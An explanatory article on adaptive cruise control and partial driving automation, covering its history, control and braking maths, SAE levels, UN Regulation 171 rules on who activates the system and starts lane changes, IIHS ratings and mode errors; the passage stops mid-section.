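# Adaptive cruise control, partial driving automation and why the driver has to switch them on

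## From cruise control to partial driving automation

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at the speed the driver sets and slows it behind slower traffic to keep a chosen time gap to the vehicle ahead. Many cars combine it with lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. When both are running, the car controls its speed and steering while the driver supervises. The technical name for this combination is partial driving automation.

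Almost none of these systems does anything until the driver switches it on, whereas automatic emergency braking, which often uses the same radar and camera, works without being switched on. ACC did not start out as a safety device and still isn't quite one, which helps explain why it doesn't run all the time, even though drivers might always want a system that keeps a sensible distance.

### Holding a speed

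Ralph Teetor, an Indiana engineer who had been blind since childhood, invented ordinary cruise control in the 1940s. The usual story is that he got the idea while riding with his patent attorney, who sped up and slowed down depending on which of them was talking. The National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Ralph Teetor* dates this to 1936. Smithsonian magazine's *The Sightless Visionary Who Invented Cruise Control* treats the story as family lore and gives more weight to the wartime speed limit and Teetor's road safety campaigning.

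Teetor applied for a patent in 1948 and received it on 22 August 1950. With the early device, the driver dialled in a speed on the dashboard, and as the car approached it a vacuum-driven piston pushed back against the accelerator pedal. The driver could stay at that speed by keeping a steady foot against the resistance, or press through it to go faster. Teetor had left out a "speed lock", which would have kept the car at speed with no foot on the pedal. His grandson told Smithsonian magazine that this was because he was very worried that people would fall asleep at the wheel. He added the lock later, while trying to persuade carmakers to install the device in their factories. With the lock, an electromagnetic motor held the speed until the driver tapped the brake.

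The lock allowed the device to hold the car's speed by itself, so the driver had to remember to disengage it. Before that, the driver had held the speed with the accelerator pedal, and the device had only provided a cue.

Chrysler put the system on three of its luxury models in 1958 and called it "Auto-Pilot". A year later Chrysler offered it across its whole range, and Cadillac sold it as "Cruise Control", which became the common name. It was a comfort feature for long drives until the oil embargo of 1973, when holding a steady speed became a way to save petrol. Nobody seems to have proposed that it should start by itself, and it is hard to see how it could have, because conventional cruise control has no speed to hold until the driver sets one.

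### Keeping a distance

Conventional cruise control also does not slow down for a slower car ahead. To do that, it needs a sensor that measures the distance ahead, and carmakers began to sell systems with one in the 1990s. Mitsubishi offered one in Japan in 1995, on the Diamante. It used a laser and could ease off the throttle and change down a gear, but it could not apply the brakes. Mercedes-Benz followed in 1999 with Distronic on the S-Class, which used radar and could also brake.

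Early ACC systems were designed for open motorways. The first international standard for ACC, ISO's *Transport information and control systems* (2002), covered only highways in free-flowing traffic. According to the owner's manual for the 2008 Acura RL, in ManualsLib's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, the system did not work below 25 mph and could not bring the car to a complete stop. Stop-and-go versions were arriving by then. ISO (2009) wrote a separate standard for "full speed range" ACC, which follows a car down to a standstill in a traffic jam and sets off again when the driver tells it to. ISO merged the two standards in 2018.

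Steering assistance developed separately. Lane keeping assistance nudges a car back when it drifts towards a lane marking, while lane centring steers continuously. Several makers had paired some form of lane centring with ACC before October 2015, when Tesla released its Autosteer function to Model S owners in a software update, under the name Autopilot. Tesla's version made the pairing famous. In 2017 General Motors introduced Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks that they are looking at the road. Ford's BlueCruise did much the same from 2021. Drivers are still supposed to watch the road when using any of these systems.

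### How the control loop works

An ACC system repeats a short cycle many times a second. First, radar measures the distance to objects ahead and how fast they are approaching, while a camera helps identify the objects and their lanes. Volvo's *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations* describes a combination of the two. The software then selects one vehicle to follow, which is difficult on a bend because the nearest object straight ahead may be in another lane. Acura warned its drivers that ACC might brake briefly for a vehicle beside them, or even for a building.

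Once the system has a target, the controller uses the lower of two speeds, the set speed and the speed that would keep the right gap. The gap is measured in time rather than distance. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the current edition of the ACC standard, defines the time gap as the clearance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, so 54 metres at 30 m/s (108 km/h) is a gap of 1.8 seconds. Drivers can usually choose among several settings. The standard allows none shorter than 0.8 seconds and requires at least one between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds.

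The last step turns all this into an acceleration. Manufacturers keep their own formulas to themselves, but a simple textbook version appears in a comparison of such rules by Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre (2019), in *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems*:

a = (g/T − v)/R + (u − v)/T

Here g is the gap in metres, T the chosen time gap, v the car's own speed, u the speed of the car ahead, and R a constant in seconds that governs how quickly the system corrects an error in the gap. Suppose the car is following at 30 m/s with exactly the right gap, 54 metres. Both terms are zero, so the car holds its speed. If the car ahead drops to 28 m/s, the second term immediately produces a deceleration of about 1.1 m/s², before the gap has changed much. The first term then corrects any error in the gap that builds up.

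Real systems respond with a delay, and Tordeux and colleagues cite an estimate of half a second to a second. They show that under this rule the time gap must be more than twice the delay. Otherwise each car in a line of ACC cars brakes a little harder than the one in front, and a stop-and-go wave grows towards the back.

### The braking limit, with numbers

ACC also has a limit on how hard it may brake, and this limit matters more than anything else in the loop in determining who has to pay attention. Tordeux and colleagues give the bounds in the 2018 ISO standard as 5 m/s² at low speed, falling to 3.5 m/s² as speed rises. An emergency stop on a dry road can reach about twice that.

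The car from the earlier example is travelling at 30 m/s, 54 metres behind another car. The car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard but not extreme, until it stops.

- The car ahead needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. Its rear bumper therefore ends up 54 + 75 = 129 metres from where the following car was when the braking began.
- ACC takes half a second to react. At 30 m/s that uses up 15 metres and leaves 114.
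- Braking at 3.5 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 30²/(2 × 3.5), or about 129 metres. The car is some 15 metres short.
- After 114 metres of braking its speed is √(30² − 2 × 3.5 × 114) = √102, or about 10 m/s.

So it hits a stationary car at roughly 36 km/h, a little over six seconds after the first brake light, unless the driver or the emergency braking system intervenes. The sensor detected the car and the controller worked as designed.

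The calculated impact speed is sensitive to the assumptions, and changing them mostly raises it. If the delay is a full second, the impact speed rises to about 14 m/s. The calculation also assumes that the brakes reach full strength immediately, but *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives a limit, taken from the standard, of 2.5 m/s³ on how fast the deceleration may build up on average at speeds above 20 m/s. At that rate the system needs 1.4 seconds to reach 3.5 m/s², and the impact speed is nearly 16 m/s. The ceiling rises as the car slows down, which would reduce the impact speed a little. A driver who had chosen a gap of 2.2 seconds would still hit the car ahead, at about 4 m/s.

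The driver can still prevent a collision by braking at 6 m/s², as the driver ahead did, if the braking starts within about four and a half seconds. That is plenty of time for a driver who is watching the road and expects to have to brake, but it may not be enough for one who thinks the car is handling the situation.

*Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) draws on tests of commercial systems and on openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program. It reports that ACC cars limit their braking, especially at high speed, and that the gap can become very short when the car ahead slows abruptly. Volvo's *Adaptive Cruise Control and collision warning* puts the limit at about 40% of the car's braking capacity. Beyond that, a light and a sound tell the driver to brake, though Volvo cautions that this warning may come late or not at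 all. Land Rover's system displays DRIVER INTERVENE when maximum ACC braking will not be enough.

ACC is built to brake weakly, partly because ISO defines its purpose as relieving the driver of work in a convenient manner, and hard braking is neither relieving nor convenient. A better reason is that ACC sometimes brakes for a building by mistake, and if it did so at full force, a lorry behind could hit the car.

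The example was also an easy one for ACC, because the radar had been tracking the car ahead while it was still moving. ISO does not require ACC to respond to stationary or slow-moving objects. For a car travelling at 30 m/s, "slow-moving" means anything below 3 m/s. A full-speed-range system will try to stop behind a vehicle that it has already tracked to a halt. But it can ignore a queue already standing beyond the next bend and still meet the standard, if the manufacturer mentions this in the owner's manual.

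### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators sort these systems with a scale from SAE International, the engineers' association of which Teetor was once president. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides up the "dynamic driving task", which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. The task does not include planning the trip.

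| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System does both | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System, but a person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System, with no one needed as a backup, in limited conditions |
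| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

ACC by itself controls speed and leaves the steering to the driver, so it is Level 1. With lane centring added, the system controls both speed and steering, which makes it Level 2. The big step is to Level 3, because from there upwards the system also monitors the road.

The levels describe the roles that designers have assigned to the person and the machine, not how capable the car is. A Level 2 system that can take a car through a city full of traffic lights is still Level 2 because its maker expects a driver to catch its mistakes. Likewise, SAE International says that a driver who stops watching the road with ACC on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

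The level describes the features engaged at the time, not the car itself. A car with every available option is at Level 0 while the driver has them all switched off. It goes to Level 1 when the driver turns on ACC and to Level 2 when the driver adds lane centring. By SAE's account, switching on these features therefore changes who does which part of the driving. SAE leaves emergency braking out of the scale because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's job.

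Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed for. An ODD can include types of road, a range of speeds, weather, light, and the presence of lane markings or pedestrians. Under the ISO standard, ACC is intended for highways closed to pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles. Honda's *About Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow*, from the manual for the 2026 Prelude, tells drivers to use the system only on motorways and in good road and weather conditions. The car can enforce some limits itself, such as a minimum speed, but many others appear only in the manual.

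Newspapers often call these systems "semi-autonomous". The term is fair if it means that the system adjusts the braking or steering by itself, many times a second, but misleading if it suggests that the car makes all the decisions half of the time. The driver chooses the road, the top speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, decides whether to switch the system on, and is meant to supervise everything it does. SAE lists both "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms.

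### What is on sale, and under what name

In 2026, ACC that can follow traffic to a standstill is common and often comes with lane centring. General Motors and Ford offer hands-free versions for mapped highways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, works on more kinds of road than most systems, including city streets, and slows and stops for traffic lights. It needs constant supervision, which makes it Level 2. Cars that drive without anyone watching the road also exist, mainly as robotaxis.

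In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed accusations against Tesla over advertising that went back to May 2021. The complaint concerned the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a line promising trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV said the cars could not do that when the advertisements ran and still cannot. Its account of the case is in SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*.

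An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found that calling these features Autopilot was misleading and broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that the naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings that December but softened the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. It stayed the manufacturing suspension permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)"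 to the other name.

The case was about words, and the DMV did not order Tesla to change what its cars do. However, Dagens' *Tesla drops Autopilot branding after public pressure pushes it back*, relying on the car site InsideEVs, reports that Tesla removed Autosteer from all new Model 3 and Model Y cars in January 2026. This report is second-hand and deserves some caution. If it is right, Tesla's best-selling new cars have lost the feature that made Autopilot famous as well as the label, and a buyer who wants the car to steer presumably has to get FSD.

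Tesla has also dropped the FSD name in Europe. It renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" there in October 2026 after Germany had called the old name misleading, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as a way to help win approval for the system. In the United States, Tesla still sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

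## What counts as switching the system on

In many cars with ACC, the driver presses two buttons to switch it on. The first makes the system ready but doesn't change how the car drives. The second, usually marked SET, stores the current speed, and the system begins to hold it. A driver could describe either press as switching the system on. Some lane-centring systems complicate this further because they start only when the road is suitable, perhaps several minutes after the driver presses the button.

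### Off, standby and active

ISO defines three main states for ACC. When ACC is off, the driver cannot activate it directly. In standby, it does not control the speed, but the driver can activate it. When active, it controls the speed or the gap. So the driver switches ACC from off to standby with the button that makes the system ready, and from standby to active with SET.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets out a more detailed scheme for systems that also steer. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments negotiate common rules for vehicles, and it took effect on 22 September 2024. The regulation covers systems that control speed and steering together on a sustained basis, which it treats as Level 2. It does not cover ACC alone, or cars sold in the United States, which has not joined the agreement behind the regulation.

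Regulation 171 defines two main modes, off and on. A system is on when someone has requested its assistance, whether or not it is providing any. A system that is on is either active, meaning it is assisting, or in standby, meaning it is producing no control output. Standby is passive if the system detects nothing that would stop it from becoming active, and inactive if the car is outside the conditions the system was designed for or some other precondition is missing.

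ISO and UNECE use "standby" slightly differently. A system in ISO's standby needs the driver to act before it starts, while one in UNECE's can be waiting for suitable road conditions. For example, if a driver presses the button on a slip road with worn-away lane markings, a system under UNECE's definition goes into inactive standby, and the driver may not have to press the button again.

Engagement is the point at which the system begins to control speed or steering continuously in place of the driver. It is automatic only if no deliberate act by the driver requested it. A system that starts steering two minutes after the driver presses a button has therefore not engaged automatically, even though the system determines when to start. The definition is harder to apply when the delay is very long. It is hard to treat a box that the driver ticked in a settings menu months ago as a request to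 take over the steering today.

### What Regulation 171 requires

Under paragraph 5.5.3.1 of the regulation, the system must be off at each new engine start, whatever mode the driver had chosen before, so a request lasts for one trip at most. The only exception is a start that the car performs automatically, as a stop/start system does at traffic lights.

"Engine start" is an awkward phrase for an electric car. *UN R171* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the documents of the UN's vehicle-rule negotiations, lists a proposed clarification that would define what counts as starting the powertrain and state more plainly that the system is off by default. The proposal is due for a vote in November 2026, according to the site's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

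The central rule, in paragraph 5.5.3.2.1, is that the system may change from off to on "only upon a deliberate action of the driver". UNECE does not list "deliberate" among its definitions, but another paragraph suggests that the concern is mistaken use. It requires the system's controls to be clearly identifiable and distinguishable, for instance by size, shape, colour or spacing, so that drivers use them correctly. A button may do several jobs, but one that drivers keep pressing by mistake would presumably not be acceptable.

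This rule covers only the step from off to on, not the step from standby to active. For that second step, the regulation lists preconditions, such as a fastened seat belt, but does not include another press. A system that is already on may become active by itself once the conditions are met. The drafters clearly expected this, because they also require manufacturers to prevent rapid fluctuation between standby and active, which would be an unlikely problem if every return to active needed a press.

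The rules for switching off are simpler. The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time, and paragraph 5.5.2.2 forbids the car from then automatically switching to any other system that continuously controls speed or steering. Suppose one button controlled both lane centring and ACC, and pressing "off" left ACC running. A driver who pressed it and took their foot off the accelerator would expect the car to slow down, but it would continue at the set speed.

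The remaining rules cover resumption, and they treat the two pedals differently.

- If the driver brakes harder than the system is braking, the driver takes over the speed, and the system may not resume that assistance without a separate act by the driver (5.5.3.4.1.1).
- If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the driver again takes over, but the system resumes by itself afterwards (5.5.3.4.1.3).
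- If emergency braking has brought the car to a standstill, the system may not start controlling the speed again without driver input (5.5.3.3.4).

UNECE does not explain why the two pedals are treated differently, but there is a good reason. A driver who presses the accelerator is usually going faster than the system would, so the car slows down when the system resumes. If the system resumed by itself after braking, it would speed the car up, and the driver may have braked for a hazard that the sensors missed. Drivers have also had a long time to learn this convention, because Ralph Teetor's speed lock in the 1950s already disengaged when the driver tapped the brake.

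The regulation is looser about steering. The driver must be able to override the system with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag. The regulation does not require a separate act before the steering assistance resumes, and small corrections, such as steering round a pothole, need not stop it.

### A motorway trip

The table follows an imaginary car with a Level 2 system that meets Regulation 171. The system needs lane markings, and its maker lets it become active by itself whenever it detects them.

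| What happens | State of the system | Who caused the change |
|---|---|---|
| The driver starts the car | Off | Nobody; off is the required default |
| The driver presses the button on a slip road with worn markings | Off to standby (inactive) | Driver |
| Clear markings begin | Standby to active | System |
| The driver accelerates past a lorry, then releases the pedal | Active throughout, with the driver controlling the speed for a while | Driver takes over the speed; system resumes by itself |
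| Roadworks hide the markings | Active to standby, with a notice to the driver | System |
| The markings return | Standby to active | System |
| The driver brakes hard for a van | Speed control stops; steering may continue | Driver |
| The driver presses "resume" | Speed control active again | Driver |
| Traffic ahead stops, and the car stops behind it | Active, holding the brakes | System |
| The queue moves off | Active | Driver or system, depending on the car |
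| A car cuts in, and emergency braking brings the car to a standstill | Speed control stops | Emergency braking |
| The driver presses "resume" | Speed control active again | Driver |
| The driver presses "off" before the exit | Active to off | Driver |

On this trip the driver requests the system once. The system starts steering automatically twice, when the markings first appear and when they return after the roadworks. The driver controls the timing only after the two episodes of braking.

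As a result, drivers have to look to find out whether the system is steering, because they cannot work it out from which buttons they have pressed. UNECE requires the car to show whether the system is in standby or active, warn the driver in good time when the system detects that it is approaching a limit, and notify the driver immediately when it has passed one.

The regulation requires the system to go into standby at the roadworks, but does not require it to resume by itself. A manufacturer may add its own preconditions for the system to become active, and one of them could presumably be another press of the button. Two cars that comply can therefore behave differently on the same stretch of road, and a driver who changes from one to the other might wait for lane centring that does not resume, or be surprised when it does.

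### Restarting in a queue

ISO's 2018 standard allows ACC to move off after a stop without a tap from the driver. Its foreword lists, among the main changes from earlier editions, that "automatic start from hold is no longer prohibited". Many people believe that the tap is always needed, and ISO is partly responsible, because the standard's scope describes a full-speed-range system as able to start again after the driver has asked it to.

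Within three seconds of stopping, such a system enters a state that ISO calls "hold", in which it keeps the brakes on. ISO defines hold as a phase in which the system is active during standstill. A car moving off by itself when the queue moves therefore does not count as the system engaging, because the system has stayed in control since before the stop.

That settles the terminology but not whether the restart is safe. While the car is stationary, drivers are tempted to look at a phone and pedestrians may cross between the cars, so it would be sensible to check that the driver is paying attention before the car moves off. As a compromise, many cars follow the vehicle ahead automatically after a stop of a few seconds, but wait for the driver to press a button or the accelerator after a longer one. The cut-off differs between manufacturers.

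Regulation 171 mostly lets manufacturers decide whether the driver must act before a stopped car moves off again. It requires driver input if emergency braking caused the stop, and it gives priority to a driver who is holding the car still with the brake. Its rules on activation and override do not require the driver to do anything after an ordinary stop in a queue.

### Modes that begin with the road

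Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise both offer hands-free driving on mapped highways, but they start it differently. With BlueCruise, the driver switches on ACC with lane centring and keeps their hands on the wheel. If the car then enters a mapped section and the camera detects that the driver is attentive, the display changes and the driver may let go. With Super Cruise, a symbol shows that the system is available, and the driver presses a button on the steering wheel to start it. Both companies have revised their systems over the years, so the details for a particular car are in its manual.

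The Ford's automatic change to hands-free driving doesn't count as switching the system on, because the system was already controlling speed and steering. The change only affects what the driver has to do with their hands. Missing it does little harm, because the driver just keeps holding the wheel. Missing the change back at the end of the mapped section is more dangerous, because the driver's hands are off the wheel when they are needed. The GM car's extra button doesn't help with this, since hands-free driving ends at a point set by the map in both cars.

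Some also argue that extra presses do harm. This argument arose under Regulation 79, the UN's older rule on steering equipment, which covers lane centring and assisted lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator. Drivers could use the lane-change function only on certain roads, and on reaching one they had to operate the control again to make the function available. According to a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, this repeated step was confusing and put most drivers off using the function. The proposal's supporters wanted a single deliberate act to cover both functions, even if the driver did so before reaching a suitable road. The car would then notify the driver on reaching one, and the driver would start each lane change with the indicator. The UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations agreed to the change in June 2023, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it as in force from January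 2024.

The amended rule follows the same pattern as BlueCruise. The driver switches the system on once, the extra function becomes available when the car reaches a suitable road, and the display shows that it is available. However, the driver still has to start each lane change, so the car does not change lanes just because it has reached such a road.

Hyundai's Highway Driving Assist is a harder case. Once the driver has enabled it in the car's settings, it turns on without another press whenever ACC is running on a suitable highway, and helps to keep the car in its lane. If only ACC was running before, the driver had been steering, so this is engagement in the full sense. Whether it is automatic depends on what counts as the driver's request to switch the system on.

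One answer is that drivers request the steering whenever they switch on ACC, because they know that steering comes on with it on highways. That is reasonable for the owner who changed the setting, but much less convincing for someone who borrowed the car, pressed a button for cruise control and got steering as well. Regulation 171 allows some features to become active together when the driver switches the system on, and others to stay off until the driver activates them separately. But the whole system has to be off at each new start, so in a car approved under the regulation, the button press, not the stored setting, would have to count as the request.

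### Help that nobody switched on

Toyota's Proactive Driving Assist acts without any request from the driver. It is on unless the driver turns it off, and it works at ordinary speeds while a person is driving. If the driver lifts off the accelerator behind a slower car or before a bend, it adds gentle braking. It can also help slightly with the steering and ease the car away from a pedestrian or a parked vehicle at the side of the road. It does all of this well before a situation becomes an emergency.

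Among ordinary products, this is the clearest exception to the rule that the driver has to switch driver assistance on. However, it does not quite meet the definition of engagement, because the system does not hold a set speed or keep the car in its lane while the driver does nothing. The driver is still driving, and the car slows down a little more readily than it otherwise would. By contrast, Tesla's function of September 2026 activates Full Self-Driving (Supervised) while a person is driving manually.

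The boundary is a matter of degree, and a software change could shift it. If the gentle braking also kept a steady gap and the gentle steering were continuous, the result would be ACC with lane centring that nobody had switched on. UNECE's definition depends on whether the assistance is "sustained", but it does not specify how many seconds that means.

### Starting a lane change

Who activates the system is a separate question from who starts each action it then takes. Speed is the simplest example. Under Regulation 171, the system reads the speed limit and must automatically reduce the speed it is working to if a new limit is lower. If it is working to 120 km/h and the limit drops to 80, the car slows to 80 without the driver's agreement, unless the manufacturer has chosen to let the driver confirm or reject such changes first. However, if the driver has chosen 100 km/h, the system keeps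 to that speed when the limit rises from 120 to 130.

Lane changes need more care because other people are using the next lane. UNECE defines a manoeuvre as a change in the car's path that takes it at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, so following a bend doesn't count. Movements made in close succession for one purpose, such as changing lanes and then turning at a junction, can count as a single manoeuvre. The regulation distinguishes three ways to begin a manoeuvre.

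In a *driver-initiated* lane change, the driver commands the move, usually with the indicator, without a suggestion from the system. In a *driver-confirmed* lane change, the system proposes the move and the driver agrees. The system must have a justifiable reason for the proposal, show it as a visual signal, and give the driver enough time to respond. Even after the driver agrees, the system may not proceed if the reason no longer applies or there is no longer room in the lane. In a *system-initiated* lane change, the system decides to make the move and notifies the driver, at least three seconds ahead where possible.

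When a driver misses the message, a car that needs confirmation stays in its lane, while one that only gives notice changes lanes anyway. Regulation 171 forbids a manoeuvre when the system has detected that the driver is disengaged, so for system-initiated lane changes it matters a great deal how well the car can detect disengagement. According to the regulation's introduction, driver monitoring looks for physical signs and cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged.

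In each case the system still has to check whether the gap is large enough, using the calculation set out in the regulation. A car coming up behind in the target lane must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and must never come closer than the distance the lane-changing car covers in one second. If a car moves out at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) in front of one approaching at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the gap closes at 8.3 m/s.

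- The regulation allows the approaching driver 0.4 seconds before braking, if the system has had that car in full view for at least a second while moving sideways. The gap shrinks by 8.3 × 0.4, or about 3 metres.
- Losing 8.3 m/s at 3 m/s² uses up another 8.3²/(2 × 3), or about 12 metres.
- The reserve of one second is 28 metres.

The approaching car must therefore be at least 43 metres behind when the wheels reach the lane marking. If the system has not detected the car for long enough, the allowance rises to 1.4 seconds and the minimum distance to 51 metres. When the sensors detect no approaching car, the system must assume that one is just beyond their range and travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower.

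The regulation is stricter about lane changes that the system proposes and the driver confirms than about those the driver commands. The system should aim not to make an approaching driver slow down, unless traffic makes it necessary, and it has to allow for an unseen car beyond sensor range travelling at 10% over the limit, up to the same ceiling of 130 km/h. The regulation's introduction makes a similar distinction about traffic law. A system must be designed to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre itself, but it does not guarantee compliance when it carries out a driver's command.

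Either way, the indicator must normally flash for at least three seconds before the car begins to cross the lane marking. A driver who objects to a system-initiated lane change has roughly that long to stop it. At 100 km/h, the car travels 83 metres in that time.

### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

When Regulation 171 took effect, it mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but had almost no rules for them. The paragraphs for the specific requirements contained only the word "Reserved". Governments have since filled them in through two "series of amendments", which work like numbered editions of the regulation.

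The 01 series of amendments provided for systems that start manoeuvres themselves and systems that do not keep prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). UNECE notified governments of the proposed text in March 2025. None objected within six months, and the amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The World Forum also voted, by 41 to none according to GlobalAutoRegs, to remove references to system-initiated manoeuvres from the regulation so that nobody would read it as already permitting them. This vote appears to concern the original edition.

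According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the 02 series extends coverage to system-initiated manoeuvres away from highways and when the car does not require hands on the wheel. It also strengthens driver monitoring and requires reports to the authorities about safety-critical events. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026.

Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought the additions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier editions were safe enough, and whether there had been any evaluation or survey before the governments amended them again. Norway's representative asked much the same.

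The replies included no evidence. The chair of the drafting group said that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix faults in the previous one. The chair of the working party said that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that data from any delegation would be welcome. The drafting group's answer is a fair account of how it divided up the work, but China had asked about safety, and the meeting approved the draft without answering that question.

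The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, objected more strongly. According to its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), the rules would let a car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on it everywhere else, including in towns. ETSC's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, called the result "a grey zone where the lines between assistance and automation are dangerously blurred". ETSC's main point is that the chief safeguard checks whether drivers are looking ahead, which they can do while thinking about something else. Its *Briefing* adds that such cars would appear to drive themselves but still need perfect supervision.

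UNECE had conceded the point about attention in its introduction to the regulation, so the dispute is over whether the remaining safeguards make up for it. ETSC is also right that Europe lacks a good way to find out. It notes that manufacturers in the United States have to report crashes involving these systems to a federal regulator, while the European Union has no central agency to monitor them. Regulation 171 does require reports to the authorities that approve vehicles, which is a start, but ETSC wants independent investigation.

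Supporters of the amendments make two arguments. The first is that people drive badly. Bocharov (2021) lists system-initiated manoeuvring among industry's main requests, alongside a list of crash causes that includes speeding, following too closely and wrong judgement. A car that picks its own gaps by the calculation above will not pull out in front of someone out of impatience, as a driver might. This is a good argument for having the system check every lane change, but a car that waits for the driver's confirmation can make the same check. To justify dropping the confirmation, supporters would have to show that asking for it does harm, perhaps because drivers take their eyes off the road to answer or start agreeing without looking. It may do harm, but a list of crash causes is not evidence that it does.

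The other argument is that these features need proper rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) records that Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom made this argument in a January 2025 proposal. They wanted cars with hands-free or system-initiated features to meet the 01 series or a later one, because the 01 series had added the technical requirements needed to make such features safe. The argument is persuasive if the features are coming anyway, since a written standard for sensors and driver monitoring is better than none, but it is a weaker reason to allow them in the first place.

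The World Forum's voting committee adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). If it follows the timetable of the 01 series, with six months for objections after notification, it should become binding around the turn of the year. Some details remain open, including the treatment of "highway-like" roads, which the working party discussed in May 2026. These presumably resemble motorways without meeting the regulation's definition of a highway. China said the idea did not fit its road classification, and Norway asked what it would do for safety. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group has paused its work until governments and industry bring it concrete proposals.

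### The IIHS ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has taken a stricter view than the UN negotiators. In March 2024 it published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial driving automation. Two of its criteria are that the driver should initiate or confirm every automated lane change, and that once ACC has stopped the car, it should not move the car off by itself after a long stop or when the driver is not looking at the road.

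None of the 14 systems that IIHS tested earned a good overall rating. Lexus's Teammate with Advanced Drive was acceptable, Super Cruise and a Nissan system were marginal, and the other 11, including BlueCruise and both of Tesla's systems, were poor. The overall ratings also reflect driver monitoring, warnings and emergency procedures, so a poor rating doesn't necessarily mean that a car restarts or changes lanes without the driver's approval. IIHS noted that in each category, at least one system did well, so manufacturers already know how to build a car that meets either criterion.

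The ratings are based on the systems' design, not on crash rates, and manufacturers have changed their software since 2024. But the ratings show how far experts differ on whether drivers should have to confirm lane changes. Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can both change lanes without the driver initiating it. IIHS marks a system down for this, while the 02 series sets conditions for selling such a system.

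## The driver must know who is driving

A driver who presses a button to start lane centring knows, at least at that moment, that the car is about to steer. If the car starts steering by itself, the driver has to notice. This difference is the basis of an argument for driver initiation that draws on research in aircraft cockpits:

1. A driver can act safely only if they know what the system is controlling.
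2. People keep better track of changes they made themselves than of changes a machine made for them.
3. Automatic engagement therefore leads to more mode errors than engagement by the driver.
4. So the driver should be the one who switches the system on.

A mode error is an action that would be right for the state a person thinks the system is in, but is wrong for its actual state. A driver who doesn't realise that lane centring is on keeps steering, and may be surprised when the wheel pulls the other way. A driver who wrongly believes it is on may not be steering at all.

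A car that nobody is steering is usually a more urgent problem than one that nobody is braking. Suppose lane centring stops at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The car runs straight on, and after t seconds it is about 30²t²/(2 × 1,000), or 0.45t², metres from the path it should have followed. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so its wheels reach the lane marking after about 1.4 seconds. The driver in the earlier braking example had about four and a half seconds.

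The driver clearly needs to know whether a system that steers is on. This matters less for help as gentle as Toyota's Proactive Driving Assist, because the driver keeps driving either way. But the evidence that people keep better track of changes they make themselves is weaker than one might expect.

### From word processors to cockpits

Psychologists first described mode errors in people using fairly simple computer programs, such as word processors. A key could do different things in different modes, so a person who had lost track of the mode would press it and get the wrong result. The program did nothing until the user acted, so errors happened only when the user did something, and the user could usually see the mistake quite soon.

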